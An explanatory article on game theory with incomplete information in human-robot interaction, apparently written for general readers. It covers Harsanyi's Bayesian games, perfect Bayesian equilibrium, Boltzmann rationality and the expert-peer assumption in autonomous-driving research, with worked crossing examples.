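# Incomplete information in human-robot interaction: why a robot should model what people do not know about it

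## What is uncertain when a person and a robot interact?

Human-robot interaction is the study of people and robots that share a space or a task, such as a driver and a self-driving car, or a factory worker and a mechanical arm. In most of these encounters, neither side is certain of the other's goals. In game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a situation involves *incomplete information* when at least one party does not know another's goals or other private characteristics.

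Suppose two cars, one driven by a person and the other by a computer, approach a crossing that has no lights or signs. If both hold their speed they will collide, so one has to let the other through, and the drivers have very little time to settle which. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such crossings as negotiation zones, where drivers convey who goes first by creeping forward or hesitating. Encounters with driverless cars are no longer unusual. The robotaxi company Waymo reached its fourteenth city in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 51,000 driverless Waymo rides a day that month in California alone.

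### The parts of the encounter

*When Shall I Be Empathetic?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) simulates two cars at a crossing of this kind, and its model illustrates the usual terms. The *state* is the position and speed of each car. Both cars start at 18 metres per second. An *action* is a choice of acceleration, from braking at 5 metres per second squared to speeding up at 10. A *reward function* turns states and actions into a number, which is higher the better the agent is doing by its own standards. Here the function subtracts the square of the acceleration, because hard braking and hard acceleration take effort, and up to 10,000 for a collision. At the end it adds a very small bonus for distance covered and subtracts a penalty if the car has not returned to its original speed.

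The *reward parameters*, written θ, are the numbers in the reward function that determine what the agent cares about and how much. Here θ is a single number that controls how early the collision penalty begins. Roughly, the penalty applies when a driver's car comes within θ/2 car widths of the middle of the crossing while the other car has not yet cleared it. For a driver with θ = 1, that distance is half a car width, which is practically contact. For a driver with θ = 5, it is two and a half car widths, so the reward function penalizes a near miss as much as a crash. Chen and colleagues call the first driver aggressive and the second non-aggressive.

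An agent's *type* is everything private about it that affects its behaviour, including θ and capabilities such as the state of the brakes. A *belief* is a set of probabilities over types, for example a 60% chance that the other driver is aggressive. The robot's software stores and revises these probabilities as a list of numbers, whereas for a person they are the modeller's way of representing a hunch.

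### Who is unsure of what

The computer does not have the person's θ. It can detect the other car slowing down or speeding up, but it has to infer the preference behind the movement.

The person doesn't know the robot's θ either. An engineer chose it or a training process produced it, and nothing on the outside of the car shows it. The person may have heard that robotaxis are timid, or may have seen one cut in last week, but either way they may be wrong about this car.

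Neither side knows what the other believes, either. A driver who hates close passes will still go first if they think the robotaxi always stops. To predict that driver, the robot needs to estimate both what the person wants and what the person thinks the robot wants. The second estimate is a *second-order belief*, a belief about a belief. The chain has no obvious end, since the person may also be wondering what the robot thinks they think. The economist John Harsanyi saw this "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" as the main reason game theory had made so little progress with unknown goals. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) set out his remedy, which still underlies nearly all work in this area.

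A different problem arises when a parked van hides one car from the other. If the robot cannot see whether the person has braked, it lacks information about a move. Game theorists call this *imperfect* information. Harsanyi warned against confusing it with *incomplete* information, which concerns the rules of the game, especially what each player is trying to get. Better sensors can fix imperfect information, but they help much less with incomplete information, because a robot with a perfect view of the other car still does not see how much its driver minds a near miss.

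A player may also not know other parts of the rules, such as what physical result a set of actions will have or which actions the other player can take. Harsanyi showed that these cases reduce to ignorance about payoffs, the total reward each player ends up with. Suppose a robot does not know whether an old car's brakes can stop it in time. The robot can treat stopping in time as an option the driver always has, and be uncertain instead about whether its payoff is so low that the driver would never choose it. A single notion, the type, can therefore cover both what an agent wants and what it can do.

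### When all goals are known

We first consider the case in which nobody is unsure of anything. The crossing is a single simultaneous choice, go or yield, and the person has the following payoffs. The numbers are invented for illustration and, as before, a larger θ means a stronger dislike of close passes.

| | Robot goes | Robot yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Person goes** | 3 − θ | 3 |
| **Person yields** | 1 | 0 |

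The person gets 3 for going first and 1 for waiting while the robot's car passes. If both stop, neither gains anything. If both go, they squeeze past each other and the person loses θ. The robot's payoffs are the same from its side, with its own θ. The game is *general-sum*, meaning that one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Both do badly in a stand-off, and two careful drivers do even worse in a close pass.

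A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. When an aggressive person (θ = 1) meets a careful robot (θ = 5), the person gets more from going whatever the robot does, 2 rather than 1 if the robot goes and 3 rather than 0 if it yields. The robot knows this, so it yields and gets 1 rather than the −2 it would get from going. This is the only equilibrium. If both are careful, there are two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice: the person goes and the robot yields, or the reverse. Game theory doesn't determine which one occurs, and real drivers rely on a convention such as priority from the right. Chen and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their simulation when two aggressive cars started level with each other.

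All this reasoning uses both values of θ. If one side does not know the other's θ, the robot can no longer tell which game it is in. If neither side knows the other's θ, the regress begins, because the robot's best action depends on the person's action, which depends on what the person expects of the robot.

### Harsanyi's lottery

Harsanyi replaced the ill-defined game with one that ordinary methods can handle. In the new game, before anyone acts, nature holds a lottery that assigns each player a type. Each player sees only their own type, but all of them know the lottery's odds, which are called the *common prior*. The players' goals are still private, but everyone now knows the rules, including the lottery. Because the players are now uncertain about the outcome of an earlier move, incomplete information has become imperfect information, which game theorists already knew how to treat.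 Harsanyi showed that the Nash equilibria of this new game, called a *Bayesian game*, serve as equilibria of the original situation.

His second interpretation replaces the lottery with a population of mixed types, from which each player is drawn at random. This suits traffic well, because a driver at a crossing meets whoever happens to come along.

The regress disappears because beliefs at every level now follow from the same odds. Suppose that 60% of all cars are aggressive and 40% are careful, that the two cars' types are independent, and that everyone knows this. A careful robot then knows that the person gives it a 60% chance of being aggressive. It also knows that the person knows this, and so on for each higher level, without further calculation.

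An aggressive driver still goes, because going is better whatever the other driver does. If other careful drivers yield, a careful driver expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0 from going and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 from yielding. So careful drivers yield, and this is the only equilibrium. When two careful drivers meet, which happens in 16% of encounters, both stop and get nothing. If each had known the other's θ, they could have settled on one of the two orderly outcomes, in which one goes and gets 3 while the other yields and gets 1. Both drivers reason correctly and hold no false beliefs, so the loss comes only from the missing information.

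In Harsanyi's formal version, a player's type includes the player's information about the others as well as preferences, such as a taste for close passes. A model could therefore contain one type of person who rides in robotaxis every week and another who has never seen one. The common prior is still an assumption, and Harsanyi treated separately the case in which the players' probabilities do not fit any common prior.

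### Games that unfold in time

Real drivers adjust continually rather than choosing once, and each can learn from the other's adjustments. A game is *dynamic* when the players act repeatedly and the state changes as a result. In *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, Soltanian and Zhang (2025) write the next state as a function of the current state and both agents' actions. A game is *differential* when time runs continuously and differential equations describe the motion, such as how speed changes position and acceleration changes speed. The distinction matters less in practice. For example, in the first version of their work, Chen and colleagues let the cars act every 0.05 seconds, as in a dynamic game, but computed the equilibria from the continuous equations.

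In such a game, an agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in every state. When the goals are known, each policy takes both agents' values of θ as inputs. Soltanian and Zhang point out that when the goals are unknown, each agent has to use its own θ and an estimate of the other's, and the resulting pair of policies need not be an equilibrium. If an estimate is wrong, an agent may be responding sensibly to goals the other agent does not have.

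*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which Fudenberg and Tirole (1991) examined in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, is the solution concept that deals with this properly. It consists of strategies and beliefs. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, lecture notes from Ohio State University, defines it formally for games in which everyone sees all the moves and the players' types are independent. At every point in the game, each type of each player must act as well as it can from then on, given its beliefs and the others' strategies. Beliefs start at the prior, and a player's actions can change beliefs only about that player, because nobody can signal what they do not know. Beliefs must also follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, wherever the rule applies. It does not apply when a player does something that had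 zero probability under the strategies, because the formula would then divide by zero. The others then adopt a new belief and update from there.

When the two careful cars have both stopped, and only careful drivers stop, each driver knows the other's type and the rest of the encounter is a game with known goals. But a careful driver might foresee this and push forward at the start to pass for an aggressive one. If enough careful drivers do so, pushing forward is no longer strong evidence of aggression. Beliefs then have to change, which changes how much a driver gains by bluffing. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, neither the strategies nor the beliefs need to change given the other. This mutual dependence makes such equilibria very hard to compute.

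### Reading goals from actions

People do not follow equilibrium strategies to the letter, so a robot needs a model that allows for mistakes. The usual one is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(λ × value of the action)

The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it, and it depends on θ. The probability of each action is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. The parameter λ determines how noisy the choice is. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and when λ is large the person picks the best action almost every time.

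*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) traces the model to work by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959 and by Ziebart and colleagues in 2010. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the exponential form by showing that, if a modeller knows only that someone's choices are good enough on average, it is the distribution that adds no further assumptions about how the person chooses.

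The model also has well-known weaknesses. It treats every departure from the best action as random, so it does not account for people who err in the same direction each time. Bobu and Scobee (2020), in *LESS is More*, object that it comes from econometrics, where people choose among separate options, while a moving body has a continuous range of paths. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model of human decisions. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, each car always takes the action it calculates to be best and uses the formula only when interpreting the other car's behaviour, to allow for modelling errors.

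Here is one such interpretation with numbers, using the table above. The robot starts from the 60% prior that the person is aggressive. It takes the person to be sure that the robot will go, and it sets λ = 1. An aggressive person then values going at 2 and yielding at 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that they go. A careful person values going at −2 and yielding at 1, which gives about 5%. The robot now sees the person go. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of what the robot saw, and rescales:

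P(aggressive | went) = (0.6 × 0.73) / (0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.96

A single action has raised the robot's belief from 60% to about 96%. If the driver were much noisier, with λ = 0.1, the same action would have raised it only to 65%. A robot that misjudges how erratic people are will therefore learn too fast or too slowly, which is one reason Chen and colleagues estimate λ along with θ.

### Incomplete information on both sides

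What a person's action reveals about them depends on what they believed about the robot. The calculation assumed that the person expected the robot to go. If the person instead expected it to yield, going would be worth 3 and yielding 0 to both an aggressive driver and a careful one. Both types would then go with the same probability, so the robot should have stayed at 60%.

In many designs, the robot is unsure of the person's θ, but its software assumes that the person already knows the robot's. This is called the *expert-peer assumption* because it treats the person as an expert on the robot. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) models the opposite case, in which the robot knows both sets of goals but the person does not know the robot's. In both approaches, one of the two parties is fully informed.

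Chen and colleagues argue that human-robot interaction is a game of incomplete information on both sides, because every agent has private reward parameters. A robot is therefore wrong to infer a person's goals as if the person already knew the robot's. They propose *empathetic estimation*, in which the robot keeps probabilities over combinations of the agents' types, including its own. For two cars, each with two possible values of θ and two of λ, there are sixteen combinations.

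The robot knows its own θ exactly, but it also stores probabilities about θ to track what an observer who started from the common prior could have concluded from the robot's behaviour so far. The robot uses its true θ to choose its own actions. When it interprets the person's actions, it has to allow for the possibility that the person is wrong about that θ.

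## Why do designers assume that people already know the robot's goals?

Designers make this assumption mainly to save computation, and they generally know it is false. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) reviewed several years of work on robots that plan around people and called the early models "disappointing in that they still assumed perfect information", meaning that each side knew everything about the other. The alternative was to solve the full game, in which both sides have private goals, and nobody knew how to do that for a moving car.

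### Why the full game is hard

Take the careful driver who pushes forward at the start of an encounter to pass for an aggressive one. Suppose that 60% of drivers are aggressive and all of them push forward, and that a fraction b of the careful drivers do so too. By Bayes' rule, someone who sees a car push forward should conclude:

P(aggressive | pushed) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4b)

The belief is 100% if no careful driver bluffs, 75% if half of them do, and 60% if they all do, so to compute it we need b, the fraction of careful drivers who bluff. But b depends on how much a driver gains by bluffing, which depends on how readily the other driver gives way, and that depends on the belief.

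In a game with known goals, a solver can avoid such circularity by working backwards. It finds the best actions for the last step, uses their values to find the best actions for the step before, and so on. This procedure fails when goals are private, because the best action at the last step depends on what the players believe by then, and those beliefs depend on earlier strategies that the solver has not computed yet.

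*A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2015) describes the search for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as one large fixed-point problem. A fixed point is an input that a calculation returns unchanged. Here the solver starts with a set of strategies, works out the beliefs they produce, then works out the best strategies given those beliefs, and must end up with the strategies it started with. It has to do this for the whole encounter at once, and no general algorithm breaks the problem into smaller pieces.

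A strategy also has more parts the longer the interaction lasts, because it has to specify an action after every possible history. If two cars each choose only between going and yielding, 20 times a second, each step has four possible outcomes. After one second there are 4²⁰ possible histories, about a trillion.

### What the structured method can solve

Vasal and colleagues made progress by looking only for simpler equilibria, which they call *structured*. In these, a player's action depends on their own current type and on a belief about everyone's types that all players share, but not on the rest of the history. For two players with two types each, the shared belief is two numbers, however long the game lasts.

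Their algorithm makes two passes. The first runs backwards in time and finds equilibrium strategies at each step for every belief the players might hold by then. The second starts from the prior and runs forwards, looking up the strategies for the current belief and updating that belief by Bayes' rule after each action.

Each backward step is still partly circular, because the belief update uses the strategy that the step is meant to find. The equation may have no solution. A finite game of this kind always has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but it need not have a structured one, and *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (2020) later addressed that question. Where a solution exists, finding it can require going through cases. With two possible actions, each type of each player either certainly acts, certainly does not, or chooses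 at random. For one belief at one step, two players with two types each give 3⁴ = 81 cases, and two players with four types each give 3⁸ = 6,561.

In the paper's worked example, two players decide in each of two rounds whether to pay for something that both enjoy. Each gets 1 if at least one of them pays. Paying costs a player either 0.2 or 1.2, and only that player knows which. In one equilibrium, player 2 pays in the first round if their cost is low, while player 1 never pays in that round. The first-round choices therefore reveal player 2's cost but not player 1's. Swapping the players' roles gives another equilibrium, and there is also a symmetric one.

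Vasal and colleagues also solved an endlessly repeated version numerically, on a grid of beliefs. In that version, a player with a low cost sometimes pretends to have a high one by refusing to pay, so that the other will pay instead. This is the same bluff as the careful driver's. It did not last in their simulation with patient players, where both sides learned each other's types within a few rounds from almost any starting belief.

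Chen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the only demonstrated solutions were for two agents and two steps. That understates what had been solved for the repeated version, but the public-goods game has no physical state. A crossing adds at least four continuously changing variables, the position and speed of each car.

### What known goals save

When both values of θ are known, the value of an action depends only on the physical state, the time left and those two values, so an engineer can compute it before the car is driven. With two possible values of θ per car, there are four games to solve. Chen and colleagues solved them from a grid of 121 starting positions and trained neural networks to fill in the values between. Even so, the networks' values on test cases were off by about 16% on average when both drivers were careful and 12% when both were aggressive. While driving, the car only has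 to evaluate the networks.

In the full game, values also depend on what everyone believes. Each car in Chen and colleagues' model can be one of four types, counting both θ and λ. If we allow only probabilities in steps of 10% and treat the two cars' types as independent, there are 286 possible beliefs about each car and about 82,000 about the pair. A solver would need values for each belief about the pair at every position and speed, and it could not compute these values separately, because the players' actions change their beliefs.

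The expert-peer assumption removes this burden. If the person already knows the robot's θ, each guess about the person's θ corresponds to one game with known goals, which the engineer has already solved. The robot uses the formula for noisy rationality to turn the stored values into the probability of the person's latest action under each guess. It then updates its estimate of the person's θ with Bayes' rule, without having to represent what the person believes.

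Designers avoid the full game because of the computation it requires, but they can reduce that computation without treating the person as fully informed. Chen and colleagues' empathetic estimation, for example, still uses stored values from games with known goals. It replaces the belief with the single most likely combination of types and looks up the values for that combination.

Dragan gives two further reasons for not solving the full game, and faster computers would remove neither. When the two sides want different things, the game has many equilibria, and the robot cannot tell which one the person has in mind. People also do not make everyday decisions by solving games. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, add that the problem of multiple equilibria remains even when both sides want the same thing. For example,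 two partners carrying a table may both want to get it through a door quickly but disagree about which way to turn it.

These are good reasons to use a simpler model of the person, but they don't justify assuming that the person knows the robot's θ, since someone who does not reason through the game is hardly more likely to have worked out θ.

### Four shortcuts

Designers have simplified the game in four main ways, which differ in what the robot and the person may each be unsure of.

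| Shortcut | What the robot is unsure of | May the person be unsure of the robot's goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the person without a game | What the person will do | The model has no place for it |
| Solve a game in which all goals are known | Nothing about goals | No |
| Estimate the person's θ, then plan | The person's θ | No |
| Solve a Bayesian game with a common prior | The others' types | Yes, with the probabilities in the prior |

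### Predicting without a game

The simplest self-driving software forecasts the paths of other cars and keeps out of their way. It ignores how other drivers react to it. Dragan notes that such a car may never merge onto a highway, or may get stuck at a four-way stop.

Prediction can be much better than this without treating the interaction as a game. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a robot that helps with a hand-finishing task, which each worker prefers to do in a particular way. They found that people followed only a few main strategies, so they sorted recorded demonstrations into types by strategy. The robot learned a reward function and a policy for each type. It then only had to infer a new worker's type, and it could choose actions that helped it do so. Participants found that the robot anticipated their actions. When the task required complicated robot positions, they also finished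 faster with this robot than when they specified its actions by hand.

The learned policy is a rule for what a type of worker does in each situation. If the workers in the demonstrations were unsure about the robot, the rule may reflect that, but the robot cannot detect when a new worker is more or less sure than they were.

Another model by the same group partly relaxes the assumption that people know the robot's goals. In this model, the person guesses the robot's plan from its last few actions and switches to that plan with a probability that depends on how adaptable the person is. The person can therefore be unsure of the robot's plan, but the model does not separately represent the person's beliefs about the goals behind it.

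### Games with known goals

A game is easiest to solve when both sides have the same reward function and know it, because the robot can then plan for both as if it controlled the person too. Dragan reports an online experiment in which 234 participants worked with a simulated robot to find short routes through a set of points. A robot that kept its original joint plan did worse than one that recomputed the plan each time the person reached a point. Both robots relied on a false assumption about the participants, but frequent replanning avoided much of the resulting loss in performance. This helps explain why designers accept models they know to be false.

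On the road, drivers do not share a goal. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave the two sides different reward functions and simplified the way the person reasons. They first learned a driver's reward function R_H from recorded driving, using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour close to optimal. They then assumed that the person takes the robot's planned actions u_R as fixed and responds as well as possible:

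u_H*(u_R) = the person's actions that maximize R_H, given u_R

The robot chooses the plan that is best for itself once it has taken this response into account:

u_R* = the robot's actions that maximize R_R, given that the person responds with u_H*(u_R)

This is a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game. The robot moves first and the person reacts, so they don't have to keep predicting each other's predictions. The 2018 paper *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* uses the same approximation "to avoid infinite regress". The robot carries out the first action of its plan, observes what happened, and plans again.

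The simulated car merged in front of a person to make them slow down, and blocked two lanes to move them into a third. At a crossing, it backed up slightly so that the person would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. In a driving-simulator study, the car also earned significantly more reward than one that treated people as moving obstacles, though the reward measured how well the car met its own objective.

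Here the person has to know the robot's plan, which is in one way more than its θ. Someone who can foresee exactly where a car will be doesn't need to know why it is going there. This assumption is mild over half a second, because a car cannot change its path much in that time, but strong over several seconds. Dragan acknowledged that in these models "the person knew everything they needed about the robot".

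*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) handles the longer timescale by splitting the game into two layers. One is a long-range game with simplified physics and full information, and the other is a short-range game with detailed physics and a simpler account of who knows what. The split is necessary even though each driver's objective is given because, according to the paper, computation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the joint state. Even without modeling the drivers' beliefs, if two cars have four variables each and the solver divides each variable into 20 steps, there are about 26 billion states.

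### Estimating the person's θ, then planning

Sadigh's group soon dropped the assumption that the robot knows the driver's reward function in advance. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combined the planner with work from later in 2016 on estimating the driver's θ during the encounter. To keep the estimation manageable, the robot assigned probabilities to a small set of driving styles, such as attentive and distracted, and updated them by Bayes' rule as it watched the driver.

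The robot could also act to learn about the driver. The planner added a second term to the robot's reward, equal to the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the driver's style. A car planning this way edged towards the next lane to test whether the driver was attentive and would brake, or distracted and would carry on. It inched forward at a four-way stop for the same reason. This worked significantly better than passively watching the driver.

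But the modeled driver still responded only to the robot's path. A real driver who sees a car edging into their lane may decide that it is aggressive and treat it differently from then on. This cannot happen in the planner because the modeled driver already has all the relevant information about the robot. The robot therefore accounts for what it learns from the probe, but not for what the person learns about it.

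Estimating first and planning afterwards is still current practice. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche, 2026) infers the players' costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, while the game is running. The method starts from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, which holds at every instant for a player who behaves optimally. In this setting, the equation requires the cost a player is incurring now to equal the rate at which that player's remaining cost falls. The method writes the unknown costs as weighted sums of chosen functions, so each observation gives linear equations for the weights. It keeps a normal distribution over the weights and updates it with each new sample without storing the old ones, which makes it fast enough to run inside a control loop.

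In one simulation, the learner acted as player 2 and observed only 30 samples of player 1's behaviour. It then simulated 10,000 possible continuations and computed bounds on the system's path over six seconds. With 99% confidence, a further continuation had at most a 5.3% chance of leaving those bounds. This guarantee covers only continuations drawn from the learner's own beliefs, so it may not hold if player 1 does not fit the model.

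A model can fail to fit because it is wrong about player 2. Bianchin and colleagues assume that the players they observe are already at a Nash equilibrium, apart from some noise. This means each player responds as well as possible to the other's actual policy, which doesn't strictly require knowing the other's costs. A driver who has never met this robot knows neither its costs nor its policy. If such a driver brakes hard because they expect the robot to cut in, the learning method can only treat the braking as noise or as evidence of a strong dislike of close passes. Bianchin and colleagues have so far run the method only in simulation and leave tests with people to future work.

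### Bayesian games with a common prior

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025) complain in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* that many game-based planners still compute one equilibrium and assume that everybody will follow it. Their planner uses Harsanyi's construction with a common prior, and its types can be driving styles, such as aggressive or conservative, or intentions, such as going straight or turning left. The other drivers may therefore be unsure of the robot's type, just as the robot is unsure of theirs.

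To solve the game, Huang and colleagues treat each type of each agent as a separate player. Two cars with two types each become four *type-players*, and each looks for the trajectory with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities of meeting the others. Normally this would mean solving four optimization problems that all depend on one another. Huang and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a single function can replace them:

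P = Σ p(type) × own cost + Σ p(pair of types) × cost of closeness

The first sum runs over all type-players, and own cost includes effort and straying from the intended path. The second sum runs over pairs of type-players from different agents. If one type-player changes its trajectory, P changes by the change in that type-player's expected cost multiplied by the probability of its type. At a minimum of P, no type-player can lower its expected cost by changing only its own trajectory, so the trajectories form an equilibrium. A game with such a function is called a *potential game*, and standard optimization software can solve it.

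A standard method that solves the whole problem at once still takes time proportional to the cube of the number of type-players, so ten cars with three types each would take roughly 420 times as long as two cars with two types each. Huang and colleagues therefore split the work so that processors can improve the type-players' trajectories in parallel. They report planning in real time in simulation and in physical experiments.

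The main condition is that both members of a pair must receive the same penalty for being close. This condition can still be met if one driver gives more weight to the same measure of closeness, because dividing that driver's whole cost function by the weight restores the symmetry without changing what the driver would do. But it fails when drivers disagree about what counts as close. In Chen and colleagues' crossing, θ determines the distance at which the penalty begins, so a careful driver may receive a large penalty for a pass that gives an aggressive driver none.

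The planner also does not model bluffing. Each type chooses a whole trajectory at the start, and the robot updates the type probabilities separately, by predicting intentions from past movement, so no driver in the game picks a trajectory for the impression it will make. The result is an equilibrium of a Bayesian game but not a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the encounter as it unfolds.

Huang and colleagues offer a variant for *contingency planning*, in which the robot follows one plan until a set time, then branches depending on what it has learned. The robot considers several hypotheses about the situation, but the other agents are no longer uncertain and respond to each hypothesis as if they knew it to be true. In terms of Harsanyi's lottery, one draw fixes everyone's type, so a driver who knows their own type also knows everyone else's.

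Even the main version requires the person's uncertainty to match the robot's calculation of it. Huang and colleagues justify the common prior on the grounds that all agents can see the same past trajectories and should draw similar conclusions from them. That is reasonable for robots running the same software, but two people who watch the same robotaxi slow down may draw different conclusions if one has just seen a video of another robotaxi running a red light.

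## What goes wrong when a robot assumes that people know its goals?

An expert-peer robot assumes that drivers know its goals, so it can explain a driver's behaviour only by the driver's own goals. Suppose someone pulls out in front of a robotaxi because they have heard that robotaxis always stop. The robot infers that this driver doesn't mind close passes, but the driver may mind them a great deal and be mistaken about the robot's goals.

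### A worked example

The size of the error depends on the numbers, and those used here are invented. Suppose an aggressive robot and a person approach a crossing, and the person is equally likely to be aggressive or careful. Either type of person has an 80% chance of wrongly thinking the robot is careful. The table gives the probability that the person drives on instead of braking.

| | Thinks the robot is careful | Thinks the robot is aggressive |
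|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive person** | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Careful person** | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The person drives on. An expert-peer robot assumes that the person knows it is aggressive, so it uses only the right-hand column. The two types were equally likely to begin with, so the priors cancel:

P(aggressive | drove on) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05) ≈ 0.92

A robot that allows for the person's mistake averages over both columns before it compares the types. An aggressive person drives on with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, and a careful one with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49. The result is much less certain:

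P(aggressive | drove on) = 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.49) ≈ 0.63

The difference comes mainly from the 0.05 probability that a careful person drives on in front of a robot they know to be aggressive. Because that probability is so low, the expert-peer robot treats driving on as near proof that the person is aggressive. But a careful person who expects the robot to give way drives on more often than not.

The joint calculation also raises the robot's second-order belief, the probability that the person thinks the robot is careful, from 80% to 90%. This helps the robot plan, because the person probably doesn't expect it to do what an aggressive robot would do next.

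More data doesn't correct the expert-peer robot's mistake. Suppose the person is careful, thinks the robot is careful, and doesn't change their mind over many such encounters. They drive on 60% of the time. The expert-peer robot expects 60% from an aggressive person and 5% from a careful one, so it becomes practically certain that this careful person is aggressive. The other robot ends up 80% sure that the person is careful. It can't become more certain, because an aggressive person who knows the robot is aggressive would also drive on 60% of the time, so the robot can only use its prior to distinguish the two explanations.

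### The two estimators

A type, written β, is a pair of values for θ and λ. Chen and colleagues store the probabilities of the sixteen combinations of the two cars' types in a four-by-four table, with a row for each possible type of one car and a column for each possible type of the other. After every step, the software updates the whole table by Bayes' rule from both cars' latest actions.

The two methods read the same kind of table differently:

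Empathetic: choose the pair (β_robot, β_person) that maximizes p(β_robot, β_person)

Expert-peer: choose the β_person that maximizes p(β_person | β_robot = the robot's true type)

The empathetic robot searches the whole table, while the expert-peer robot searches only the row for its own true type. The empathetic robot may therefore choose an entry that has the wrong type for the robot. It uses only that entry's estimate of the person and still plans with its own true θ.

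This approach treats the person's beliefs more crudely than the worked example does. Every entry still describes a game in which both sides know both types. The approach allows for a mistake by the person only because the entry that fits best may contain a false type for the robot.

The most probable entry also may not contain the person's most probable type. Suppose the belief assigns 40% to an aggressive person who thinks the robot is careful, 35% to a careful person who thinks the robot is careful, and 25% to a careful person who thinks the robot is aggressive. The most probable entry contains an aggressive person, although the person is careful with probability 60%.

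Both methods then discard the probabilities, so a type that leads by 51% to 49% produces the same action as one that leads by 99% to 1%. Chen (2021) acknowledges this flaw in *Game-theoretic Empathetic Parameter Estimation in Two-Vehicle Interaction*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, but accepts it because planning with the full belief would take much more computation.

### Mistaking an aggressive driver for a careful one

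In the reverse case, the robot is careful, but there is an 80% chance that the person thinks it is aggressive, and the person brakes. The probabilities of braking are one minus those in the table. The expert-peer robot uses the left-hand column and assigns a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% to "careful". Averaging over both columns gives 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.34), or about 71%.

The gap is only nine points, compared with 29 in the first case, but this error is more dangerous. A robot that overestimates a driver's aggression gives way when it doesn't need to, which mostly loses time. *How Shall I Drive?* (Ren, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) describes a Waymo car that got stuck at a crossing because drivers on the other road never quite stopped, and it took this to mean that they wanted to go first. A robot that overestimates a driver's caution may go first, in front of someone who doesn't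 mind a near miss. Suppose a robot goes whenever it estimates less than a 25% chance that the driver is aggressive. The expert-peer robot estimates 20% and would go, while the other robot estimates 29% and would wait.

The driver's restraint may also be temporary. An aggressive driver who braked because the robot looked dangerous has less reason to hold back once the robot slows down and turns out to be careful. In the table, their chance of driving on rises from 60% to 90%. The expert-peer robot doesn't foresee this change because it assumes the driver always knew it was careful.

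In the worked example, both robots at least agree on the more likely type. Ren and colleagues simulated a case in which the expert-peer assumption reversed the answer. A careful robot met an aggressive driver at a crossing. Each car repeatedly chose how far to travel over the next 100 time steps, from −1, which meant backing up, to 5. After 17 steps the driver was creeping forward at 1. The driver's equilibrium motion at that point depended on both cars' types:

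| Driver's type | Driver takes the robot to be | Driver's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0 |
| Aggressive | Careful | 5 |
| Careful | Aggressive | 0 |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 1 |

Creeping forward at a speed of 1 fits only an aggressive driver who thinks the robot is aggressive too. The expert-peer robot had ruled out that possibility because it was careful and assumed the driver knew this. It expected a speed of 0 from a careful driver and 5 from an aggressive one. The observed speed of 1 was closer to 0, so the robot concluded the driver was careful. It kept approaching, switching between high and low speed, and began to back off only at step 37. The empathetic robot identified the driver as aggressive earlier and stopped before entering the crossing.

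This was a single simulated encounter with hand-picked settings, so it shows how the misreading can happen but not how often it does. Ren and colleagues did not establish under what conditions a robot has to allow for the other side's mistakes to reach the right estimate.

### Who is to blame for a wrong prediction?

The idea of allowing for the other side's mistakes came from research on robots that work with other robots. *Who to Blame?* (Liu, Zhang and Tomizuka, 2016) considers several robots that each minimize a cost the others don't know. It shows that conventional learning methods can make such a system unstable, because each robot ignores that the others are also learning.

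Kambam (2018), in *Multi-Agent Coordination and Control under Information Asymmetry*, explains the two strategies that Liu and colleagues compared. With "blame me", a robot that mispredicts another robot's action assumes that the other robot acted perfectly and that only its own estimate was wrong. With "blame all", it assumes that the other robot may have acted on a wrong estimate too.

In an invented example, two robots push a load together. Each aims to push with 16 units of force, minus 0.6 for every unit it expects from the other. If both knew this, each would push with 10. If each instead mistook the other's 16 for 17.6, it would expect 12.5 from the other and push with 8.5.

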